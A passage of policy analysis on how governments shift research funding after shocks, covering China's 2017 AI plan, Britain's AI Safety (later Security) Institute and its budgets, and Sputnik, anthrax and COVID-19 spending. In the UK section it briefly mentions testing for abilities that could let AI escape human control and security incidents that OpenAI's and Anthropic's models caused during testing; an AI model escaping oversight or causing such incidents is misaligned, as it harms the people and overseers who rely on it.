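Something that happened between July 2016 and February 2017 got AI onto the list. The Obama administration published three AI reports in late 2016, and the first, in October, set off another large spike in Baidu searches. In 2017, *Foreign Policy* ran an article headlined *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*. Scholars from a government institute and the technology company Tencent were studying American strategy closely and wrote that the United States had issued more AI policy reports than any other country.

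The timing fits American influence better than it fits AlphaGo, but the overlap in content is weak evidence. Both governments wanted research on human-machine collaboration, shared data for testing, standards, a larger workforce and work on law and ethics. Any committee planning AI research in 2016 would have included most of these. The Chinese plan also has numerical targets, which the American one lacks. Ding considers American influence a reasonable hypothesis, but warns that it may rest on assuming that another government interprets events as one's own would.

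The research content has a clearer origin. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had proposed AI 2.0, and the computer scientist Yunhe Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, set out the case in five directions:

- turning large amounts of data into usable knowledge
- "crowd" or "swarm" intelligence, which combines the efforts of many people online
- "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
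- hybrid systems in which people and machines work together
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles

All five became research priorities in the 2017 plan. Pan mentioned AlphaGo as a breakthrough that had shocked the media and raised expectations of AI, and later as an example of the first direction. But he argued that AI depends more on its surroundings than on research breakthroughs, citing the spread of the internet and sensors, demand from industry and cities, and the growth of data. He also thought machines unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years. Much of his programme grew out of the academy's existing work on smart cities, big data and manufacturing.

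So the academy already had a proposal when attention rose, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), two of the contributors also argue that the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and used the plan to stay relevant. AlphaGo most likely raised the subject's standing and brought the plan forward, and China would probably have had some national AI plan by about 2020 without it. AlphaGo was also an unusual focusing event because nobody was hurt. The alarm was about falling behind, so the natural response was to build more AI.

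### Targets, research and safety

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the State Council's targets, which come in three steps.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | Level with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | The world's "primary AI innovation center" |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
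| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security | More complete laws and norms |

A trillion yuan was about $150 billion at the time. Ding compared the targets with a market research firm's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the first target required tenfold growth in three years.

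For basic research, the drafters took Pan's five directions and added advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. They also listed eight applied technologies, the last of which was natural language processing. They wanted machines that could converse freely with people, but didn't single out language as the route to more general abilities. Few people did in July 2017. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, only the month before.

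The plan mentions safety in several places, using the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", for everything from cyberattacks to social stability. It calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", a platform to test the security of algorithms, and evaluation of how complex, risky and interpretable new systems are. It directs officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. Much of this is in a chapter of "guarantee measures", alongside tax breaks and science education, but the chapter of main tasks includes the testing platform and makes interpretability a goal of basic research on machine learning. The plan has no counterpart to the 2016 American plan's paragraph on confining a system or teaching it human values.

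Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, compared the document to a list for Santa Claus, with some phrases included only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. American plans similarly tend to give every interested agency a heading, but the Chinese agencies had more to gain from being included because their plan was more closely tied to funding.

### From the plan to the money

The State Council set no budget for the plan. It told officials to make full use of existing funds and to let companies and investors supply much of the rest. It called the research structure "1 + N". The "1" was the new AI megaproject, which covered basic theory and shared technologies. The "N" stood for existing programmes that officials should steer towards AI, including other megaprojects, the National Key Research and Development Plan and the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation.

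The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work and controlled most of the central government's research money, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The White House office that writes the American plan has no comparable budget. By the end of 2017 the Chinese effort involved 15 central agencies, and the industry ministry had issued its own three-year plan with measurable targets, which DigiChina's *Translation* reproduces.

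The project documents show the link from plan to grants. In *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, the megaproject's first 2020 call for proposals, officials wrote that they were carrying out the 2017 plan and repeated the five directions. Their first topic was neural networks modelled on the brain, with at least a million neurons, that would need far less labelled data and could explain their results.

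The Natural Science Foundation consulted similar people. In *人工智能的回顾与展望*, a review of AI's past and prospects, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018) reported on a forum about what the foundation should support over the next five years. Its themes were brain-inspired computing, the foundations of AI, and AI for process industries such as chemicals and metals. Three of the sixteen authors worked at the foundation. Pan was another author, so the people who proposed the priorities were still advising on them.

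Provinces and cities had their own money and sometimes acted before the central government. A month before the plan appeared, Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry. That is more than the US federal government spent on AI research in 2025, but the fund was for industry, and such funds don't necessarily spend the full amount announced.

### Extension since 2020

AI did rise in rank among the sciences. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, listed AI first among seven frontier fields of research. The previous cycle's plan for emerging industries had listed it sixth among 69 tasks. The lists are of different kinds, but the rise is clear, and it came before ChatGPT.

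Within nine months of ChatGPT's release, the government had rules in force for public generative AI services. In March 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Natural Science Foundation launched a research programme on AI for science alongside the existing priorities. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. This gave Chinese leaders little reason to overturn the plan, since DeepSeek had nearly caught up without any change to it.

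In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI Plus" policy, which CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* translates. The policy mainly aims to spread AI across nearly the whole economy by 2035. For research, the State Council asked for work on several technical paths and for more data, computing power and trained people. It also strongly backed open-source models. Officials were paying attention to capabilities. Science and Technology Daily's *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025) introduced the policy by describing the rapid advance of large models.

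The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this course. In China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026), the engineering academician Chen Xiaohong expects the AI Plus initiative to be a key driver of the economy in that period. The emphasis has moved from research towards use, which is reasonable now that the technology has started to work. Within AI research, though, officials have mostly kept the 2017 directions and added large models, open source and AI for science. They have not published a ranking that would show a change in priorities.

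Safety has gained more in governance than in research. The State Council included AI legislation and security assessments in AI Plus, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* describes a flexible approach with different tiers of oversight. In the People's Daily, Zhang and Huo (2025) quoted President Xi Jinping's wish for AI that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable". China also proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and is now promoting a world AI cooperation organisation. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions presented a joint safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. These additions are another case of layering, and they don't show how much research the state funds.

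No public figure separates AI safety research from other Chinese research, and no yearly table like NITRD's covers Chinese AI spending as a whole. The researcher He found direct funding "difficult to quantify" in 2017. The sums she could find included 2.8 billion yuan ($404 million) for smart manufacturing in 2016 and 1.05 billion yuan ($152 million) for Internet Plus infrastructure in 2017, but these paid more for factories and networks than for AI research. Adding provincial funds would count some money twice and include money that never arrived. The share for safety could therefore have doubled without outsiders seeing it, although nothing in the lists of priorities suggests that it did.

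### Change on a schedule

Five-year plans give Chinese officials regular dates for changing priorities. ChatGPT came out in the second year of one plan and DeepSeek's model in the last year of the same plan, while drafters were preparing the next. The planning schedule may therefore explain part of any delay in responding to ChatGPT. It can also make policy changes look more abrupt than they are, because one document combines several years of small adjustments.

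The plan's fixed targets, such as leading the world by 2030 or building a trillion-yuan industry, don't depend on any particular kind of AI. Officials who planned for big data and swarm intelligence can meet them with language models without revising the text. The State Council ordered yearly assessments and asked officials to adjust to "new trends in technological development", but it has not published a new version of the plan since 2017.

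Changes made outside the regular planning schedule are therefore the most informative. In February 2017, the government added AI to its megaprojects for 2030, seven months after announcing a finished list. The addition came eleven months after AlphaGo's first victory and four months after the first American reports on AI, and a Chinese proposal was already prepared.

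## The United Kingdom, 2023: a safety institute beside the research budget

Britain responded to ChatGPT faster than China had responded to AlphaGo. Within five months ministers put £100 million into an AI taskforce, and within a year they turned it into a permanent institute for AI safety. Meanwhile the main public funder of British AI research carried on much as before.

### From two unfunded promises to a taskforce

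The government already had a national plan. DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, had published the *National AI Strategy* in 2021. It aimed to invest in AI research and skills, spread AI to every sector and region, and govern it well. Under governance, ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a very capable system that pursues goals people didn't intend. The American plan first named "existential risk" twenty months later. But the British commitments were thin. The last two of ten governance actions were to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety across departments and to work with researchers on preventing catastrophic risks, and neither came with money.

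| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 13, 2023 | Ministers announce a taskforce on foundation models in a review of foreign and security policy |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | An open letter, with Elon Musk among the signatories, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| April 24 | Ministers give the taskforce £100 million |
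| May 30 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic join many researchers in a one-sentence statement that AI poses a risk of extinction |
| June 7 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| June 18 | Sunak appoints the investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
| November 1–2 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

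Ministers announced the taskforce a day before GPT-4 came out and nine days before the open letter, so neither can have prompted it, but ChatGPT probably did. Its purpose that spring was mostly economic. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure for foundation models and to AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Safety mattered because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

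The warnings changed the taskforce's purpose. In April, Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI". Ministers renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and split its work in November. The safety research and testing went to the new institute, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The work on AI in public services and on national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February. So a group that ministers had set up to speed the adoption of AI was testing it for dangers about six months later, without anyone having to win a separate argument for a safety budget.

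Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". This is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence on the institute than anyone has of AlphaGo's influence on the Chinese plan, since the minister in charge publicly named the cause. But she was writing for a summit, where a dramatic account of the institute's origins was useful.

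The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test models for abilities that help people do harm, such as giving advice on chemical weapons; effects on society, including bias; weaknesses in their safeguards; and abilities that could let a system escape human control. They would also do research that companies and universities were neglecting. The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe.

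### Why the money moved within months

Few people in Britain could have stopped the taskforce. Sunak's party had a majority in the House of Commons, and Parliament almost never amends a department's spending, so the main obstacle to a new programme is the Treasury. Sunak had run the Treasury until the previous July, and the taskforce reported directly to him and Donelan. Its American counterpart depended on Congress and got up to $10 million for its first year.

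Officials modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, a small team led by a venture capitalist who answered to the prime minister. Kingdon argues that policy windows favour people who have a proposal ready. Officials had a form of organisation ready but no worked-out programme of safety research, and in November DSIT was still giving examples of projects the institute "may pursue".

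The sum was small too. Even if the taskforce had spent £100 million in one year, that would have been half a percent of the £20 billion the government planned to spend on research and development in 2024–25. It was new money, so no research council had to give up any funding.

The small sum may have mattered more for the institute's survival than for its speed. Ministers had moved just as quickly in March 2023 on £900 million for a supercomputer and shared computing for AI researchers. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour shelved the supercomputer in August, saying the previous government had never set aside the money. It revived the project in 2025 at £750 million. The institute kept operating through the change of government.

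### A new layer over the old one

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils and the main public funder of research. In *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), published in February, before the national strategy, UKRI put its AI portfolio at more than £1 billion, including £410 million of strategic investments "using or supporting" the development of AI. Donelan (2024) again put the figure at "more than £1 billion" in a letter to a House of Lords committee. Six months later Clark (2024), a minister in the new Labour government, put it at "over £1 billion" in *Artificial Intelligence*.

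These figures are a poor measure of change. They add up the full value of grants that run for several years, not yearly budgets, and "more than" could cover a good deal of growth. New spending included £117 million for 12 doctoral training centres in October 2023 and £85 million for nine research hubs in February 2024. But the councils already funded work of this kind, and Donelan presented the new money as a way to train people and keep the science base strong.

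Nobody counted British safety research before 2023, so its share of the total can only be estimated within limits. Suppose the £1 billion portfolio ran over five years, or £200 million a year, and the taskforce added £50 million a year, all for safety. The £200 million is roughly in line with Scully's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which put all government investment in AI since 2014 at £2.5 billion, or about £280 million a year. If safety's old share was *s*, its new share was (200*s* + 50) / 250, which is at least twice *s* if *s* was one-sixth or less. If the £900 million for computing also counts as AI research money, spread over the same five years, safety's share at least doubled only if it started below about 8 percent. It almost certainly did, so safety's share of British public AI research money at least doubled, which counts as a reordering.

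It was also a nearly pure case of layering. Ministers set up a new body inside a department, gave it its own money and staff, and did not change the research councils. If they had closed the institute a year later, safety would have been in about the same position as in 2021.

The councils' own plans show this. In 2021 UKRI had three aims for AI research: next-generation technologies, responsible and trustworthy AI, and applications. In February 2026 it replaced that document with a framework of six priorities, the fifth of which is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". That priority lists safety as a technical topic alongside assurance, explainability and reducing bias. The foreword mentions alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, together with environmental impact and regulation. The first priority now includes agentic AI, so the drafters had followed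 the technology, but they did not give safety a more prominent place.

The total shifted in 2023, but the main funder's priorities did not. Layering is the more informative of the two descriptions, because the doubling was easy from such a low base. It also helps predict what came next. When a goal has its own separate body, its share depends partly on how much the government spends on everything else.

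### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told staff to test models from any source, open or closed.

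Of the four areas of testing from 2023, only the one on society lost much. Kyle kept the research on loss of control, and cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The institute's grants show the same change of emphasis. Its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants of October 2024, aimed to protect society from threats such as deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research* reported that the first phase was worth £4 million, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £5 million in grants of the same size. Two of its themes were preventing failures in finance, healthcare and energy,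 and keeping people able to monitor and overrule AI systems that act on their own.

The Alignment Project, launched in the summer of 2025, was Britain's largest investment up to then in research on controlling advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment team. Ministers had taken "safety" out of the institute's name five months before the launch, but in this case the research was not cut.

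The funders of the £27 million include UKRI, the Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropies, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also tests some of these companies' models. That doesn't make the research worse, but a programme that relies on such donors could shrink for reasons unrelated to British policy.

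The Alignment Project's fund has not grown since. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that a second round was expected later in the year, but the institute has since closed applications and says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The government spent more than four times as much on the 12 doctoral centres of 2023.

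### The argument about present harms

Critics have said since 2023 that all this drew attention away from the harm AI already does. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred unions, charities and researchers signed an open letter to Sunak arguing that people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms, and that the summit left those people out in favour of companies and distant risks. After the government renamed the safety institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed body's work.

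Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. This division of labour is sensible in principle. A team that tests whether models can help build weapons needs security clearances and close relations with a few companies, and neither helps much in finding out whether a bank's software is unfair. But the challenge opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 for companies, less than 1 percent of the institute's annual spending.

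The critics' claim is weak on money but stronger on attention and expertise. The institute's budget was additional, and in October 2024 Clark still listed Responsible AI UK and BRAID, two research programmes on the ethics and social effects of AI, among UKRI's investments. But the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and has early access to the best models, which no other part of the British government can match. In 2023 its list of things to test included biased outputs. Since 2025 its staff have been told to concentrate on other things, so the critics had a better case after the change of name than when the institute opened.

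### A flat budget, then more money

In 2023 Sunak's government promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if it could show it still needed the money. Labour more or less kept the promise. The 2025 spending review included £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. The institute would get £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years "to maintain current operations", which is a gradual cut after inflation.

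UKRI's AI funding, by contrast, is rising. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £1,584 million for AI over the same four years, more than for any other industrial sector. UKRI warns that its new categories can't be compared with earlier budgets, so we can't tell how much of this is growth since 2023. The yearly figures within the period are comparable, and they more than double while UKRI's whole budget rises 8 percent. The table is in millions of pounds, and its UKRI AI line combines research programmes and support for companies.

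| Financial year | Institute | UKRI's AI line | Institute's share of the two | Share with £40 million more a year from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 244 | 20% | 20% |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 363 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 455 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 524 | 10% | 16% |

The institute's share only approximates the share that goes to safety, because UKRI also funds some safety research and the table leaves out supercomputers, but the direction is clear. Under the 2025 plans, the institute's share would halve by the end of the decade without any minister having to announce a cut to safety research.

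The last column comes from an announcement on October 24, 2026. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the new chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million for the institute but did not say which years it covers. If spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the money would add £40 million a year and keep the institute's share near its present level for two years before it slipped.

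Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package, including the £120 million, at about £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI. The biggest item is a £165 million biosecurity initiative with a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £130 million goes to two cyber programmes that will use AI to find vulnerabilities and strengthen defences. Most of the package is meant to protect against people who misuse AI, and much of it pays for using AI. The institute's £120 million is the only large item that clearly pays for studying whether AI systems themselves are safe.

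Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the package to the security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during testing that year. The timing fits, since DSIT had planned to keep the institute's funding flat for four years and the Treasury abandoned that plan within twelve months, soon after the incidents became public. But this was also Healey's first Budget, and a new chancellor might have wanted an AI package anyway. The Treasury's stated reasons were cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled" threats, along with a wish to depend less on foreign technology.

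To double the institute's share from 20 to 40 percent within two budgets, the government would have to give it nearly £300 million in 2028–29. Even if the whole £120 million arrived in that one year, the institute would have only £180 million.

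## Three older shocks to research funding: Sputnik, anthrax and COVID-19

People have compared AlphaGo and ChatGPT with Sputnik, but both are too recent for anyone to know how long their effects on research budgets will last. The US government put large sums into science within about a year of each of three older shocks: Sputnik, the anthrax letters of 2001 and the arrival of COVID-19. Sputnik and the anthrax letters also raised yearly research budgets for decades. COVID-19 killed far more Americans than the other two but barely changed yearly budgets.

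### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that could put it in orbit could also carry a hydrogen bomb to an American city. "Everybody became absolutely terrified," the defence analyst Eilene Galloway recalled in the Space.com article *50 Years Ago*. According to American Heritage, Senators Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy saw a chance to make President Eisenhower less popular and pushed a science and education agenda.

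| Date | Response |
| --- | --- |
| November 1957 | Johnson, the Senate majority leader, holds hearings on Soviet missiles |
| Early 1958 | The Pentagon sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA |
| July 1, 1958 | The National Science Foundation's enlarged budget takes effect |
| July 29, 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating the space agency, NASA |
| September 1958 | The National Defense Education Act becomes law |

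The National Science Foundation (NSF) had the new money nine months after Sputnik's launch, when fiscal 1959 began in July 1958. Fiscal years then ran from July to June. NSF's appropriation rose from $40 million for fiscal 1958 to $134 million for fiscal 1959, according to *The National Science Foundation*, a short history Mazuzan wrote as the agency's historian. NSF's published series, given here in millions of dollars, shows obligations, the sums it committed each year.

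| Fiscal year | Research | Education | Total | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 16.0 | +28% |
| 1957 | 22.0 | 14.3 | 38.6 | +142% |
| 1958 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 49.5 | +28% |
| 1959 | 66.3 | 61.3 | 132.9 | +168% |
| 1960 | 88.4 | 63.7 | 158.6 | +19% |
| 1968 | 350.2 | 134.7 | 500.3 | +8% |
| 1969 | 292.9 | 123.1 | 432.5 | −14% |

NSF's spending more than doubled in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik, and its education spending quadrupled. Reports about how well Soviet schools taught science and mathematics had worried Congress, which pressed a reluctant NSF to train high school teachers. The agency paid for one small summer institute for teachers in 1954, and by the summer of 1957 it had institutes in all but five states. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was therefore increasing NSF's funding before the satellite went up. But growth had slowed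 by fiscal 1958, and spending then rose by $83 million in 1959, almost four times the 1957 increase. The old trend seems unlikely to have produced a rise that large.

Several of the new programmes also had origins before Sputnik. In June 1957 NSF officials told the budget office that university laboratories were wearing out, and recommended cautious federal help with research buildings. In Mazuzan's account, Sputnik "merely" sped the government along that course.

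The education act is the best example of an old proposal that suddenly became popular. The Senate had passed bills for federal aid to education in three successive Congresses, and all had died in the House, according to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures. On the day of the launch, the Senate committee's chief clerk, Stewart McClure, wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill, to remind him of those defeats. McClure suggested presenting the next bill as a defence measure, and Hill and his House co-author, Carl Elliott, named it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Elliott was on the road holding education hearings when the news came. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, his aide Mary Jolley remembers him saying they had better hurry home because this was their chance.

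Hill and Elliott's National Defense Education Act funded more than missile science. In its first year, according to NSF, officials distributed $30.5 million for student loans to 1,201 colleges and awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships. Fewer than half of the fellowships went to students of biology, physical science and mathematics. In the terms of punctuated equilibrium theory, Hill and Elliott changed the policy image from federal meddling in schools to national defence while keeping most of the policy.

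NSF's budget has never returned to its level before Sputnik. By 1968 it was ten times as large as in 1958, though Mazuzan attributes much of the growth in the 1960s to the baby boomers reaching college and to President Johnson's wish for a larger federal role in education. But education's share of NSF spending, which rose from 22 percent in 1956 to 46 percent in 1959, fell to 27 percent by 1968 and under 3 percent by 1982.

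The new organisations lasted too. Both houses of Congress created committees on space, and the House committee, which had a technically trained staff, also took charge of general science policy. Eisenhower appointed the first presidential science adviser, and in 1962 Kennedy gave the adviser a permanent office. The committee members, their staff and the advisers still had an interest in science budgets after the public had stopped worrying about satellites.

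Sputnik also meets the test for a reordering if the test is applied to federal research as a whole. *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from the Science Coalition, an advocacy group, reports that federal research spending doubled in four years. NSF's budget more than tripled in two, so its share of that spending doubled within two budgets unless the total rose by more than 60 percent in those two years, which is unlikely if it took four years to double.

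### The anthrax letters, 2001

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organisations and, later, senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds most federal research on infections, was then spending about $40 million a year on biodefence, or protection against biological weapons.

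The table is in millions of dollars and comes from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to critics.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence | Other NIAID spending | Biodefence share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 39% |
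| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 38% |

The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for laboratory buildings. With that money included, biodefence spending rose from $42 million to more than $1.5 billion in two budgets and then hardly changed for three years, which closely matches the textbook pattern of a punctuation.

On January 26, 2002, less than four months after the first anthrax death, the Bush administration announced that it would request $1.5 billion for bioterrorism research at NIH in 2003, according to CIDRAP's *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism research for 2003* (2002). NIAID did not bring outside experts together to review a research agenda until February, so officials had named the sum before they had a detailed plan for spending it.

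NIAID had already been giving out biodefence grants since 1997, and had 95 in 2001. Its director, Anthony Fauci, was an effective sponsor. In *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, an account of his plans, Fauci said the White House wanted results that doctors could use and would not pay for research for its own sake. He planned to spend nearly $600 million on drugs and vaccines, according to California Healthline's *Fauci Details NIH Plans for FY 2003 Bioterrorism Spending*.

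The timing also spared him a fight over money, because biodefence could grow without cuts to research on other diseases. Congress had promised in 1998 to double the NIH budget over five years, and fiscal 2003 was the final year. Agres (2002), in *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget*, put biodefence at about 40 percent of that year's $3.7 billion increase.

University scientists nonetheless got less of the new money than the headlines implied. NIAID's *Budget Overview and Historical Trends* shows that the institute's total spending rose by $1,368 million between 2002 and 2003. About a third of the increase went to development contracts, 27 percent to construction, and only 18 percent to the ordinary project grants that most researchers depend on. Funding for these grants rose, but their share of the whole budget fell from 64.5 to 47.4 percent.

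### Did biodefence displace other microbiology?

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to the director of NIH from more than 750 microbiologists, who argued that biodefence had pulled money and people out of research that mattered more for public health. They compared NIAID grants in the five fiscal years up to 2000 with those from then until January 2005. Grants for work on the microbes most likely to be used as bioweapons rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell by 27 percent, and grants for model microbes, which biologists use to learn how cells work, fell by 41 percent. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists then made a similar complaint.

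NIAID replied that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which is true but accounts for only part of the drop. On a yearly basis, the two declines are still about 16 and 32 percent. NIAID's better objection is that the critics looked at grants from just four review panels, when between 21 and 30 panels were reviewing applications on how bacteria work. A microbiologist whose grant had moved to a panel outside those four would have appeared to have lost funding to biodefence.

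NIAID also published its own count of project grants.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biodefence grants | 82 | 95 | 491 | 887 |
| Cost, in millions of dollars | 21 | 27 | 205 | 484 |
| Other grants | 3,168 | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Cost, in millions of dollars | 1,162 | 1,324 | 1,483 | 1,622 |

Grants outside biodefence grew until 2003 and then fell by about 6 percent, but stayed above their 2001 level. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget was no longer growing quickly. It also argued that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without biodefence, because the administration had already decided to give that money to some agency for biodefence.

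That argument is persuasive about the total, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint. The "other grants" include work on HIV, malaria and the immune system, and growth there could hide a decline in basic bacteriology. NIAID did chart a large rise in all grants on bacterial physiology, but that count presumably includes biodefence grants. If so, a microbiologist who switched from a harmless laboratory bacterium to plague would count as growth in NIAID's chart and as a loss in the critics' letter. NIAID more or less accepted that people were switching, and argued that scientists always move towards new fields with many open questions.

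The boundary between biodefence and other microbiology research was blurred. Before 2003 the general microbiology budget paid for some work on anthrax and plague. NIAID moved that work to the new biodefence line and spent the freed money on other grants. Biodefence money also paid for research on tuberculosis and salmonella, which kill people even when there is no attack. Some of the growth in biodefence was therefore relabelling, and some of its benefits went to ordinary medicine. Biodefence probably took little money from other research, but it did change what many microbiologists worked on.

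The change lasted. The government paid for two national and 13 regional high-security laboratories, and *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes 16 years of bipartisan support under Presidents Bush and Obama. Biodefence remained one of NIAID's three main research areas for a quarter of a century, with emerging diseases added to the label. In fiscal 2025 that wider category still received $1.9 billion, or 37 percent of NIAID's spending on outside research.

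The anthrax letters came just after September 11, and NIAID named both as reasons for the money. Five deaths from mailed anthrax in an ordinary year might have led to much less funding.

### COVID-19: the vaccine

On May 15, 2020, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments to produce COVID-19 vaccines. By October 15 it had committed at least $10 billion to six vaccines, under contracts worth at least $18 billion in all (Congressional Research Service, 2020). By the following March, commitments had reached at least $20 billion, according to *The Funding* by GAO, Congress's audit office. In ten months, the government had committed about twelve times what NIAID's biodefence line received in all of 2005.

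The science moved quickly because some of it had been done before the pandemic. NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2023*, its budget case to Congress, explains that its scientists had already studied the spike protein on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. They used that work to design a stabilised form of the new virus's spike, which several of the successful vaccines, including Moderna's and Pfizer's, rely on. SARS was on NIAID's list of biodefence subjects by 2005. That doesn't prove that biodefence money paid for the spike research, but the field that had to respond in 2020 was the one that had grown because of the anthrax letters.

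Little of the $20 billion changed research priorities. Much of it paid companies to build up manufacturing and deliver doses. Pfizer's first contract, worth nearly $2 billion according to WGCU (2021), was for doses and would end once they were delivered. The government renamed the programme in 2021. By January 2022, when GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) appeared, it had dissolved the programme and transferred its duties to the health department.

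NIAID received a $1.5 billion emergency supplement in 2020, on top of its regular budget of $5.9 billion. Its regular budget then grew more slowly than before the pandemic. It rose by about 5.8 percent a year from 2018 to 2020, by 3.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, and almost not at all from 2023 to 2026, according to the appropriations history in NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027*. Spending on outside research into biodefence and emerging diseases fell from $2,016 million in 2021 to $1,946 million in 2025, without adjusting for inflation.

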